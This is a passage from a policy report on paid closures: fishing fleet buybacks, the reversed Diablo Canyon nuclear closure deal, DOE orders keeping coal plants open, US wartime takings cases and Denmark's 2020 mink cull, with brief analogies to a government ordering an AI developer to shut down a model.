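Suppose a government scraps 20% of a fleet, but those boats landed only 8% of the catch. If each boat's share of the catch reflects its catching power, the fleet keeps 92% of its original power. The European Commission has estimated that technical progress increases a boat's catching power by about 3% a year. At that rate, the remaining boats regain the fleet's original power in about 2.8 years (0.92 × 1.03²·⁸ ≈ 1).

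| Years after the buyback | Power if the scrapped boats landed 8% of the catch | Power if they landed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 80 |
| 1 | 95 | 82 |
| 2 | 98 | 85 |
| 3 | 101 | 87 |
| 5 | 107 | 93 |
| 8 | 117 | 101 |

The fleet had a catching power of 100 before the buyback. If the government had bought boats that landed 20% of the catch, the reduction would have lasted seven and a half years. In both cases the fleet remains less powerful than it would have been without a buyback, so the buyback still has some effect. But to hold catching power steady, the government would have to remove about 3% of it every year. If it kept buying the same kind of boat, that would mean scrapping about 7% of the fleet each year.

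These figures assume that nobody uses an idle licence or buys a new boat. Either would shorten the time.

### Europe's smaller but more powerful fleet

The European Court of Auditors made a similar calculation for the 12 countries that belonged to the EU in 1992. Their fleets shrank by 29% in tonnage and engine power between 1992 and 2008. If the catching ability of the remaining boats grew by 3% a year, it would have increased by 60% over those 16 years. The auditors concluded that the combined fleet could catch 14% more than before, despite the public money spent on shrinking it.

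The 14% figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If boats had improved by 2% a year, the fleet's catching power would have fallen slightly, and at about 2.2% it would have stayed the same. Buybacks also caused only part of the 29% reduction, since high fuel prices, mergers and declining fish stocks drove boats out of business too. The calculation therefore can't show how much the buybacks achieved. It does show that tonnage and engine power were the wrong measures, because governments could meet their targets for both while their fleets became better at catching fish.

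The auditors' study of individual schemes is stronger evidence against the buybacks, because it shows that governments paid for boats that hardly affected the fish they were trying to protect. One French scheme was reported to have cut the capacity of 36 boats by a third, but it actually cut it by 6%, because most of the boats it counted as scrapped were already leaving under earlier schemes. In response to the audit, Maria Damanaki, the EU's fisheries commissioner, said she wanted to stop funding scrapping and let owners trade fishing rights within each country (MercoPress (2011)).

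### New England and the Bering Sea

Between 1995 and 1998, the US government spent $24.4 million to buy 79 boats that caught cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish off New England. It avoided buying inactive boats by requiring owners to show that most of their fishing income came from these species. The 79 boats had landed 19% of the catch in 1996. Owners also had to scrap or sink their boats or commit them to a use other than fishing.

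But the government had bought fewer than 5% of the 1,763 permits. About half of all permit holders had landed no more than 1,000 pounds of these fish in 1996, many of them none, and they were free to fish more. By 1998, 62 previously inactive boats had started catching these species. GAO reported that they had more than two-thirds of the potential capacity of the 79 boats the government had removed, judging by length, tonnage and horsepower.

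The 62 boats had not yet used most of this capacity. In 1998 they caught about a tenth as much as the 79 bought-out boats had in 1996. Sellers who bought other boats and returned to the same fishery added another 5%, so about 15% of the reduction in actual fishing had been reversed within months of the buyback's end. GAO also interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers. Twenty-six were still active in the fishery they had been paid to leave, some of them as crew. Nine were now mainly catching lobster, which was already overfished in much of the area.

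In 1998, Congress passed a law to buy out nine of the 30 factory trawlers that caught pollock and processed it on board in the Bering Sea off Alaska. The buyout cost $90.2 million. Taxpayers provided $15.2 million, and the remaining $75 million was a federal loan to Alaskan pollock fishermen. The nine ships had caught about 10% of the fleet's pollock. The law required the owners to scrap eight of them and permanently barred the ninth from US commercial fishing.

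The law also closed the fishery to new factory trawlers, except as replacements for existing ones, and limited the remaining 21 ships' entry into other fisheries. It encouraged the owners of those ships to form a cooperative that guaranteed each member a share of the catch, so they no longer had to race each other and had little reason to invest in more capacity. The cooperative voluntarily withdrew another four ships. In total, the fishery lost 13 of its 30 trawlers, although the government had arranged payment for only nine.

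GAO found that the capacity had not returned by 2000, but that was only two years after the law passed. The government had also closed entry, scrapped ships and ended the race for fish all at once, so it is hard to say which measure mattered most. The Bering Sea was also an easier case, because a few owners of large ships can agree more easily than hundreds of small-boat fishermen. Still, the comparison with New England suggests that destroying boats is not enough when others can replace them.

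The reductions from Washington State's salmon buybacks appeared to last because few of the remaining permit holders had any reason to fish more. The state retired 827 permits between 1995 and 1998 for about $14 million, but did nothing to prevent other permit holders from doing so. The salmon catch fell by 40% between 1994 and 1998, and prices were weak. GAO warned that fishermen would start using their idle permits if conditions improved. Some sellers had continued fishing in other states.

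### What happens when owners expect a buyback

The usual criticism of fishing boat buybacks is that capacity gradually returns. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) also modelled what happens if owners expect a buyback. A fishing boat has few other uses, so an owner who invests in an overcrowded fishery risks losing much of the purchase price. This risk normally discourages people from buying too many boats. If they think the government will buy some of the boats later, they have less to lose, so they invest more.

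In a simplified example, a new boat costs €1 million. With 100 boats in the fishery, each can expect to earn €1 million over its lifetime after running costs, and every extra boat reduces each boat's earnings by €10,000. Without a buyback, nobody has a reason to buy the 101st boat. If owners expect a buyback to be worth €200,000 to each of them on average, because they will either sell their boat or face fewer rivals, they will keep adding boats until there are 120. The government can then pay to scrap 20 boats, which returns the fleet to 100, the size it would have been if nobody had expected a buyback. There will also be fewer fish, because 120 boats will have been catching them in the meantime.

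The government could announce that it will never pay, but owners may not believe it, because once there are too many boats, a buyback may well be its best option, whatever it said earlier. Economists call this a time consistency problem. Owners can also judge by past behaviour, since British Columbia has held five salmon buybacks and the EU ran one fleet programme after another.

Closing the fishery to new boats limits the problem, but existing owners can still upgrade their boats or keep idle licences in the hope of selling them. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues write that giving each owner a tradable share of the catch may not completely solve the problem either, and suggest combining such rights with taxes.

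Clark and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and there is little evidence of how much owners overinvest. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports an anecdote from Norway, where boat owners planned to fund their own buyback but dropped the plan when they learned that the government was willing to pay. This suggests that owners respond to the prospect of public money, though these owners saved their own money and did not buy extra boats.

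### What makes a buyback last

Before the remaining boats become more profitable, the government has to close the fishery to new entrants and cancel, buy or restrict unused licences. It also needs to stop sellers from returning with another boat. In 2000 US officials were considering a rule that would have required regional fishery councils to restrict new entrants and upgrades in some buybacks, but they planned no such rule for buybacks paid for as disaster relief. If the main aim is to help fishermen through a bad year, barring them from fishing afterwards can seem harsh, but without that condition the government is mostly paying them an income.

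Scrapping the boats prevents their use in another fishery. British Columbia tried to recover some of its costs by selling boats instead. Many did not sell quickly, so the government had to pay for their upkeep, and some sank.

Owners who remain also need limits on what they can catch, because rules about boats are easy to get around. If the government restricts length, owners can fit a bigger engine, and if it restricts engines, they can spend more days at sea. A guaranteed share of the catch works better because an owner gains little from getting to the fish first. After introducing tradable quotas for most of its fleet, Denmark reduced the fleet's tonnage by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without paying owners to scrap boats. Owners who wanted to expand could buy quota from those who wanted to leave. The European Court of Auditors cautioned that this might be harder to copy where boats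 catch many species together.

A buyback can make fishermen more willing to accept such limits. Many trawler owners on the US Pacific coast were struggling to repay their loans before a buyback that the industry financed through a government loan. Afterwards, the smaller group who remained made more money and began designing a system of tradable quotas. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* describes this as unimaginable before the buyback, though it relies on personal accounts. The payments removed some likely opponents and helped the rest afford a stricter system, but the owners still had to agree on one before new investment used up the gains.

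## Diablo Canyon and closure deals that were reversed

Unlike scrapping a fishing boat, an agreement to close a power plant can be reversed. In 2016 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) agreed to close Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, by August 2025. The plant is still running, and in April 2026 the federal government licensed it to operate into the 2040s.

### The 2016 agreement

PG&E made the deal, known as the Joint Proposal, with two labour organisations and four campaign groups, according to Oil & Gas 360's *PG&E, Labor and Environmental Groups File Diablo Canyon Joint Proposal*. The campaign groups included Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC).

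PG&E did not need much persuading to close Diablo Canyon. Its licences for the two reactors would expire in November 2024 and August 2025, and it had applied for 20-year renewals. By 2016 it thought that closing the plant would probably cost less than running it until 2044, because demand was falling and renewable power was getting cheaper. NRDC's *Diablo Canyon Closure Decision Missing Critical Elements* estimated that customers would save at least $1 billion. Most of the money at Diablo Canyon was for people who did not own the plant, whereas Germany paid its coal companies mainly for forgone profit.

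The environmental groups got a closing date, a promise that PG&E would withdraw its renewal application, and a commitment to replace the plant's output with emissions-free energy. Workers were to get retention pay for staying until the end, retraining for decommissioning or other jobs in the company, and severance pay. The plant needed skilled staff until its last day, and without retention pay they would have had good reason to leave early for more secure jobs. Power Magazine reported that San Luis Obispo County was to get nearly $50 million to offset falling property tax revenue. The request for the local community later rose to $85 million.

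PG&E wanted to recover these costs through electricity rates, so it needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In January 2018 the commission approved the closure but cut the money by half. It rejected the entire community payment because no law authorised it. Michael Picker, the commission's president, said that rates should pay for "utility services and not government services", according to Utility Dive. The CPUC pointed out that PG&E could still pay the community with its shareholders' money.

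Later that year, the California Legislature overruled the regulators with *CA SB1090*, which required them to approve the community settlement and the retention programme in full. It also required them to prevent the closure from increasing greenhouse gas emissions.

| $ million | PG&E's request | Approved in January 2018 | After the new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff retention | 352.1 | 211.3 | 352.1 |
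| Retraining | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Local community | 85.0 | 0 | 85.0 |
| Total | 448.4 | 222.6 | 448.4 |

Courthouse News describes the $352.1 million as covering both retention and retraining, but NRDC's total of $448 million adds up only if retraining was funded separately. About 1,500 jobs were at stake, so the retention money came to roughly $235,000 per employee over seven years. PG&E also recovered $18.6 million it had spent on the licence renewal it was abandoning, according to ABC30's *Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant retiring by 2025, officials say*.

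The agreement dealt well with the foreseeable opposition. The unions signed it, the county stood to gain from it, and the owner wanted it. State politicians worried about blackouts later reversed it, and no payment to workers or the county could have removed that worry.

### The reversal of 2022

California suffered a series of power outages during a heat wave in 2020, and forecasts of electricity demand rose. In 2022 the legislature passed Senate Bill 846, which directed that Diablo Canyon run through 2030. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had changed his position on nuclear power that year, signed it. The state also offered PG&E a loan to help pay for the extension. Federal support followed, including $271 million that the Department of Energy awarded in August 2026, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Diablo Canyon receives $271M from DOE to support extending operations* (2026).

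PG&E applied to renew the reactors' licences in 2023 and kept the reactors running past the licences' original expiry dates while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the application. On 2 April 2026 the commission renewed the licences until November 2044 and August 2045. But the 2022 law requires the legislature's approval for any operation after 2030, as Power Magazine's *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant* explains.

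Baustin (2026) reported in *Local officials push Sacramento to extend nuclear power plant operations* that 54 local officials asked Newsom and the legislature in August 2026 to extend the plant's life again. Newsom declined a few days later and left the decision to the next administration, according to Velie (2026) in *Newsom won't extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*. The plant will therefore close in 2030 unless his successor and the legislature agree to keep it open.

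It is unclear how much of the $448 million PG&E had paid out by the time of the reversal. Most of the money had bought things that could not be returned. Retention pay had kept experienced staff at the plant for several years, which also made the extension easier because the plant still had its operators. The community money was meant to cover lost taxes, but that loss moved from 2025 to at least 2030. The county will have received its compensation early if the plant closes then, but the payment will look more like overcompensation if the plant runs into the 2040s. Customers had also paid for a licence application that PG&E dropped, and the company filed another one seven years after the deal.

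A clause requiring repayment if the plant stayed open would have done little good. The state decided to keep the plant open, but the clause would have taken money from workers and a county that had honored the agreement.

### Coal plants brought back or kept open

Germany had a similar experience in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies and the government let coal units return to the market from reserve. These included lignite units that it had been paying owners to keep on standby. The payments had ended the units' normal operation but preserved the option to use them again by keeping them in working order, so they could return quickly. The lignite units left the market again in 2024.

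In the United States, the federal government has kept plants open against the wishes of some owners and states. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order power plants to operate in an emergency. The department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, mostly for short crises such as storms, and 61 in the next two years, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Some recent orders required owners to keep plants available after their planned closing dates. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the department can renew it without limit.

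The Centralia coal plant in Washington State had one of the longest-standing closure agreements. In 2011 the state and the plant's owner, TransAlta, agreed that one unit would stop burning coal by the end of 2020 and the other by the end of 2025. TransAlta received no buyout and itself paid $55 million for energy efficiency, retraining and local development. In return it got years of notice, tax and regulatory exemptions, and faster consideration of a gas plant. The Missoula Current quotes Christine Gregoire, the governor who made the deal, saying that "what you leave behind is untenable" if a state simply shuts a plant and walks away.

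TransAlta closed the first unit on time. In December 2025, about a week after the company confirmed that it would close the second unit, the Department of Energy ordered it to keep that unit available. The latest order runs until 11 December 2026, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Northwest Coal Generating Plant Online* (2026).

Centralia has generated no power under these orders, but TransAlta spent about $20 million complying with the first one, including $11.6 million on coal and diesel (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump administration order cost WA coal plant $20M, company says*). Federal energy regulators decided that utilities in the Northwest must pay nearly all of this (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*).

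Consumers Energy had planned for several years to retire its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, and both the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. In May 2025, a week before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open. The plant kept generating, and keeping it open has since cost the company more than $300 million, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

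On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court struck down the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), finding that the department had exceeded its emergency powers. The court held that a possible shortage at an unspecified time was not an emergency, especially when the state and the grid operator could prevent one themselves. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and in November issued a seventh order for the same plant, as CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* reported.

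The Department of Energy says its orders have prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever been needed to avoid a grid emergency. The department's case looks weak for some of the other plants. It delayed the retirement of six plants in 2025, and two of them generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026, according to Howland's *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing* (2026). Indiana Public Media's *Michigan wins coal plant case, but Indiana's plants still remain open* (2026) reported that one owner, CenterPoint Energy in Indiana, had asked the government not to renew the order for its unit, which it called "inefficient and increasingly unreliable".

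These American cases show that a plant may stay open even when its owner agrees to close it. TransAlta, Consumers Energy and CenterPoint were all ready to close their plants, so paying them more would not have made the closures happen.

### Why a payment stops working

Compensation is based on what a plant seems to be worth when the owner signs. Suppose a plant would earn $30 million over its remaining life and the owner accepts $40 million to close it. A few years later, a power shortage raises the value of running it to $200 million. If restarting costs $20 million, the owner would gain $180 million by reopening, and would still gain $140 million after returning the original payment.

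Restarting a plant is worthwhile whenever its new value exceeds the cost of restarting it plus any penalty. A government has little control over the plant's value, because scarcity depends on weather, wars and demand. Growth in AI data centres is already making old power plants more valuable. SAN's *What a California nuclear plant extension says about the future of energy* cites a forecast that US data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035, about twice California's record peak demand. The government can raise the cost of restarting or the penalty, but it can also waive a penalty it imposed.

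Closure deals are most at risk of reversal between signing and closure. Diablo Canyon's agreement allowed nine years and Centralia's second unit had fourteen, long enough for the politics and the power market to change. Long notice helps workers and gives time to build replacements, so governments can't simply shorten it. But if investors expect old plants to stay open past their closure dates, they have less reason to build new ones. The judges in the Campbell case similarly said that keeping a retiring plant running distorts the prices that encourage investment. A reversal can therefore help create a shortage that is then used to justify another reversal.

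### Penalties, licences and dismantling

Washington State tried to make burning coal at Centralia too expensive. TransAlta's exemption from the state's carbon market ended in 2025, and in 2026 the legislature removed the tax and regulatory exemptions from the 2011 deal. The company estimated that power from the plant would cost $83–113 per megawatt-hour, excluding start-up costs. Average prices in the region exceeded $83 on only about 16 days in the previous year. Carbon allowances alone would cost about $78, compared with about $30 for the coal.

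These costs give grid operators a strong reason not to call on the plant, but it is unclear whether they kept it idle. The plant had stopped generating in December 2025, before the new law passed, and the federal orders required only that it be available. A penalty is cheap and can take effect at once, but it depends on later governments leaving it in place.

Giving up a licence slows a reactor's return, because the owner has to satisfy a regulator again. PG&E agreed only to let its licences run out and to withdraw its application to renew them. When the state reversed its decision, the company applied again before either licence had expired. A reactor that has already shut can also restart if its equipment is intact. The federal government has lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to help restart a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

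Dismantling a plant is harder to reverse because no politician can waive the cost of building a new one. In the example above, if rebuilding cost $1 billion, nobody would do it for $200 million. Removing and destroying a few parts that take years to replace could be enough, and would cost less than clearing the site. Restarting is far easier for an AI developer that has kept a copy of a model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work.

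Converting a plant to another use can also help. TransAlta plans to turn Centralia's second unit into a gas plant and has signed a deal to supply Puget Sound Energy from it. The conversion would reuse much of the equipment, so TransAlta would keep some of the site's value without burning coal, and would lose money by going back to coal. Environmental groups are fighting the plan because they do not want a new source of gas emissions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Idled TransAlta Centralia coal power plant generates a natural gas fight* (2026).

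The main objection to disabling a plant is that the public may need it. Ed Orcutt, a state representative from the Centralia area, said of Washington's coal bill, "We can't respond if there is an emergency", News From The States reported. Germany's experience in 2022 supports him. A temporary return to coal adds some pollution but may be justified to maintain the electricity supply, so a government could reasonably pay for a reserve with strict limits on its use. The case for a reserve is much weaker if even a brief return could cause the harm that the withdrawal was meant to prevent. In that case, the government should withhold part of the payment until inspectors confirm that the asset has been disabled.

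## Emergency closures: wartime seizures and Denmark's mink cull

In an emergency, a government may not have time to agree on a price or send inspectors before it pays. Germany ordered eight reactors to shut in March 2011 and settled with the power companies a decade later. During the Second World War, the US government took over coal mines and a laundry, closed gold mines and blew up oil terminals, and the courts later decided what it owed. In November 2020, Denmark's government told farmers to kill every mink in the country, although the law allowed it to order this only on infected farms and those nearby.

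### When a closure counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". In the simplest kind of taking, the government acquires the property, such as a field for a new road. The government's obligation is less clear when it only restricts how owners can use their property. Courts treat such a restriction as a taking only if it is severe enough, and *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the two tests they apply.

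Under the "total wipeout" rule, a regulation is automatically a taking if it leaves the owner with no economically beneficial use of the property. If some use remains, judges apply the Penn Central test, named after a 1978 case about plans to build above New York's Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had based the investment, and whether the "character" of the government's action resembled an outright seizure.

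Suppose a safety rule cuts the value of a factory from $10 million to $3 million. The factory still has some use, so the total wipeout rule does not apply. The 70% loss helps the owner's case, but a court might still refuse compensation if the industry has always been heavily regulated and the government has no use for the factory. The outcome is hard to predict because the test has no set weights for the factors.

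Musser adds that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. The Supreme Court decided its main wartime cases before it adopted either test, and their results depended largely on what the government did with the property.

### Businesses the government ran

In May 1943 the US government took possession of most of the country's coal mines to prevent a national strike. It made mine officials agree to act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property!" One operator, Pewee Coal, lost $36,128.96 during the five and a half months of government control.

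All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1951 that the government had taken Pewee's mine, but they disagreed about whether it should pay for the losses. Four thought a government that runs a business should bear its losses, as any other operator would. Justice Stanley Reed feared that rule would be disastrous if the government had to take over a railway with a long record of losing money. He would have compensated owners only for losses the government had caused. The other four justices would have paid nothing, because Pewee had not shown that it had lost anything of value.

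With Reed's vote, Pewee received $2,241.26, about 6% of its loss, mainly to cover a wage increase that the government had ordered. A lower court had refused to award the rest, and Pewee did not appeal, so the justices never decided whether it was owed more.

The army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who ran the company stayed on as manager. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776 for damage to the plant, but nothing for the customers it had lost.

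In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court said that when the government takes a business temporarily, the owner should receive the rent a tenant would have agreed to pay. The family that owned the laundry had argued for the fall in the plant's market value instead, but the justices pointed out that a plant might be worth just as much when it was returned, in which case the owner would receive nothing for years of use.

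The justices also held that the government owed the family compensation for its customer base if a buyer of the business would have paid for it. If the army had taken the plant permanently, the government would normally have owed nothing for the customer base, because the family could have used the money for the plant to start again elsewhere. But the taking was temporary, so the family expected its plant back. If it had opened a second laundry in the meantime, it could have ended up with two that it could not run at a profit.

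Customer loyalty is hard to value, but one method is to check whether the business earned more than a normal return on its buildings and machines. The laundry made an average profit of $39,375 a year. The family valued the plant at about $650,000, which implied a 6% return, and the government argued that this was too low to show that customer loyalty added any value. The government's own experts valued the plant at no more than $455,000, which implied a return of about 9%. A high valuation of the plant would therefore help the family claim more rent but weaken its claim for lost customers. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the loyalty had any value and, if so, how much.

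### Businesses the government closed or destroyed

The government was much less generous to gold mines. By 1942 copper mines were short of skilled workers, and officials hoped closing the gold mines would release miners and equipment. In October the War Production Board, which controlled wartime industry, ordered non-essential gold mines, except the smallest, to stop digging new ore within seven days and to stop everything but maintenance within 60. The order lasted until June 1945.

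In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the mine owners were entitled to nothing. The government had not occupied or used the mines, and it had no need for the gold. The Court also considered temporary limits on business insignificant compared with the lives and freedom others had lost in the war without compensation. The government had estimated that it might have to pay $30–60 million if it lost.

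Justice John Harlan, who dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, wrote that this was the only US order of the war that expressly shut down a lawful and productive industry. The owners had lost all profitable use of their mines, and the government had got everything it wanted from them. He thought it absurd that the owners' right to compensation should depend on a formality such as whether officials had planted a flag at the mines.

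Harlan's objection is strong. The gold mine owners could not work their mines for nearly three years and received no compensation, while Pewee received some for a mine that kept operating. Under these rulings, a government saves money if it orders an owner to close instead of taking over the business. That distinction could matter to an AI developer told to switch off a model.

In December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on Manila, the US Army told Caltex, Shell and other oil companies that it was requisitioning their terminals there. It finished demolishing the terminals on 31 December, while Japanese troops were entering the city. After the war, the US government paid the companies for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals.

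In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that refusal. The army had destroyed the terminals only to keep them from the enemy and had never meant to use them. The majority compared this with pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading, for which governments traditionally did not have to pay. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the army had taken the terminals to help win the war just as surely as if it had requisitioned food, so the public should bear the cost.

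| Business | What the government did | What the owner received | Years from government action to Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pewee Coal | Ran the mine for five and a half months | $2,241 | 8 |
| Kimball Laundry | Ran the laundry for over three years | $70,000 a year, $45,776 for damage, and a chance to claim for lost customers | 7 |
| Gold mines | Ordered them to close for nearly three years | Nothing | 16 |
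| Manila oil depots | Destroyed them | Payment for fuel and transport equipment, but not for the terminals | 11 |

British judges reached the opposite conclusion in a very similar case. In 1942, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation because the demolition was planned and was not battle damage. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to such compensation, including for property already destroyed.

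Burmah Oil won in court 22 years after losing its property, but it could not collect because Parliament overrode the ruling. The US Congress could not have used an ordinary law to cancel compensation that the Constitution required. Because Parliament can do this in Britain, owners there have good reason to ask for the money before handing anything over.

### Why the owners cooperated

These American owners had little choice about giving up their property, so their cases provide little evidence about whether compensation wins consent. Ignoring the gold mine order was a crime. The Kimball family could dispute the amount it received, but the army had already taken over the laundry.

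The oil companies seem to have expected payment. Caltex insisted on a pencilled receipt for its terminals and fuel, and an engineer from one of the companies became an army officer to help carry out the demolition. In court, the companies accepted the army's right to destroy the terminals and argued only about compensation. The hope of payment may have made them more cooperative, but Japanese planes were bombing the area and Japanese troops were approaching, so refusing would have achieved little.

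Fear of having to pay can also stop officials from acting. In the Caltex ruling, the justices recalled an old story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor refused to pull down forty wooden houses because he feared being held liable, and half the city burned. The justices used the story to support a rule that the government owes nothing. But the state could also have solved the mayor's problem by guaranteeing to compensate the owners and protect him from lawsuits, which would have been fairer to the forty households.

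The War Production Board could order the gold mines to close, but it could not force the miners to dig copper. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the number who moved was "disappointingly small". Other industries were offering higher wages, so paying miners to transfer would probably have helped the war effort more than compensating the mine owners.

Some of the companies might have closed anyway, because earlier wartime rules had stopped gold mines from buying new equipment. A lower court dismissed three companies' claims because they could not show that they would have kept operating without the order. Even in an emergency, a government that wants to avoid overpaying later needs a record of each business's condition before the closure.

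### Paying does not make a seizure legal

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had not given him that power. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. The government had to give up the mills, and the strike went ahead.

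A takings claim generally concerns how much the government must pay for something it was allowed to do. If the government was not allowed to act, an owner can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to stop. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the gold mine case that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction rather than compensation. An emergency plan with plenty of money but no legal authority could therefore collapse within weeks.

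The steel companies could get their mills back because Truman had not damaged them. If a government destroys property before a court can intervene, as Denmark's did with its farmers' mink, an owner who later proves the order was unlawful can at best recover money.

### Two days from warning to order

In 2020, Denmark was the world's largest exporter of mink fur, and the coronavirus was spreading through its mink farms and from there to people. On 2 November, Kåre Mølbak of the Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's infectious disease agency, told officials and the industry about a mutated variant called cluster 5. Early laboratory tests suggested that antibodies were less effective against it, so the vaccines then in development might be less effective too.

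The agency delivered a written risk assessment the next day, and senior ministers arranged a meeting that evening. On 4 November, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced on live television that all mink had to die, including the breeding animals. She said the risk assessment could not be negotiated or discussed.

Granskningskommissionen, an inquiry set up by the Danish parliament, reported in 2022 that the government had clearly lacked the power to order a nationwide cull. The law allowed it to order culls only on infected farms and those within 7.8 kilometres of them. The inquiry called the announcement of the cull grossly misleading, and found that the instruction to the police and the food agency was clearly unlawful and had no legal force. It did not examine whether the cull was medically necessary.

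The government tried to pass a law within a few days, but it could not get the three-quarters majority needed to skip the normal parliamentary timetable. Parliament passed the law in late December, after farmers and the authorities had killed nearly all the mink. Waiting for the law would therefore have delayed the cull on farms outside the infected zones by several weeks. Ministers might have considered that too dangerous in early November, but later in November the health ministry said that cluster 5 had probably died out, which made the haste harder to defend.

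### A bonus for killing mink quickly

The government also offered farmers a bonus of 20 kroner (a little under €3) per mink if they emptied their farms within ten days, or five days for herds of fewer than 7,500 animals. A farmer with 10,000 mink could earn about €27,000. Ministers had no legal power to pay this bonus, even on infected farms, and had not checked whether it complied with EU state aid rules.

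The bonus was meant to get farmers to cull their mink quickly, and was separate from compensation for their losses. This was sensible, because compensation that farmers will receive anyway gives them little reason to hurry. The bonus was also cheap, since even if every farmer had qualified, paying it on 17 million mink would have cost 340 million kroner, less than 4% of the 9 billion kroner that Denmark later budgeted for mink farmers.

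It is unclear how much the bonus affected what farmers did. Most of the animals were dead within weeks, and Granskningskommissionen thought that finishing in a reasonable time without the farmers' help would probably have been completely unrealistic. But farmers had also heard the prime minister say that the authorities would kill the mink if the farmers did not. On 6 November the food agency wrote to all of them, and the police had instructions for contacting farmers outside the infected zones. The commission found it understandable that farmers took the announcement as an order, although legally it was only a very strong appeal.

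The farmers complied before they knew how much compensation they would get for losing their businesses. They had good reason to expect some, since the government had promised the bonus as "extra" compensation and Denmark already compensated farmers whose infected animals it culled. But police were involved, so the farmers' compliance was hardly voluntary.

### What Denmark agreed to pay

The government and several other parties agreed on the compensation on 25 January 2021, almost three months after the announcement. They expected to pay more than 19 billion kroner (€2.6 billion) to compensate about 1,000 farmers for the cull and help them change their businesses, according to the Oudtshoorn Courant's *Denmark to pay billions over virus shutdown of mink industry* (2021). That is over 1,200 kroner per mink, based on the paper's count of 15 million animals.

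The largest part of the money needed approval from the European Commission, whose decision describes a scheme of 12.9 billion kroner. About 9 billion was for farmers, who would receive an average of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) each. About 4 billion, almost a third of the total, was for businesses that depended on mink farming but did not own the farms. Suppliers rarely get that large a share of a buyout, and they got no comparable share in the US tobacco and German lignite deals.

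MLex's *Commission acknowledges implementation by Denmark of a € 255.5 million Danish scheme* (2021) reports that another scheme, worth 1.9 billion kroner, did not need prior approval. The two schemes total 14.8 billion kroner, which is only part of the January estimate.

EU officials approved the larger scheme in early April 2021, less than three months after the Danish deal, but took more than two and a half years to approve Germany's payment to RWE. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, accepted that the new variants had posed a serious threat to public health, according to Agence Europe's *Denmark allowed to pay €1.74 billion to mink farmers in pandemic context*. Denmark was also paying for animals that were already dead, whereas Germany wanted to pay for profits that RWE might have earned decades later.

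Approval was quick, but payment was slower because valuers had to assess each farm individually. A modern farm was worth much more than one whose owner was about to retire. The scheme gave Denmark until 1 April 2027 to grant the aid, more than six years after the cull. Denmark also changed the scheme's terms, and the European Commission approved another amendment in October 2023, according to its *Authorisation for State aid pursuant to Articles 107 and 108* (2023). The 2021 budgets were therefore forecasts, and the final cost depends on the valuations.

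### The price of acting first

It is hard to tell how much the speed of the cull added to what Denmark paid. The government could no longer offer farmers a lower price in exchange for keeping their animals, and acting unlawfully had weakened its bargaining position. It also needed other parties' votes to make the cull legal, which gave those parties more influence over the compensation. But farmers who had already killed their mink could no longer hold out for more money by refusing to cooperate. The compensation was probably generous more because the government was politically embarrassed than because farmers could still block the cull.

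An American farmer might have received much less. The Caltex ruling cited a 1909 case in which US soldiers in Cuba had destroyed a factory because they thought it harboured a contagious disease, and the owners got nothing. The destruction happened during a military campaign, so a court might treat a peacetime cull differently, but the case suggests that a farmer could not count on the Constitution for payment.

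Denmark's agriculture minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned within two weeks of the cull's announcement. The inquiry found that Frederiksen had misled the public but had not knowingly broken the law, according to Bloomberg's *Danish Premier 'Grossly Misled' the Public on Mink Culling, Probe Finds* (2022). A party that supported her government then forced her to call an early election, which she won. Several senior officials faced possible disciplinary action. Officials who remember this may hesitate in the next emergency, even when they have the legal power to act.

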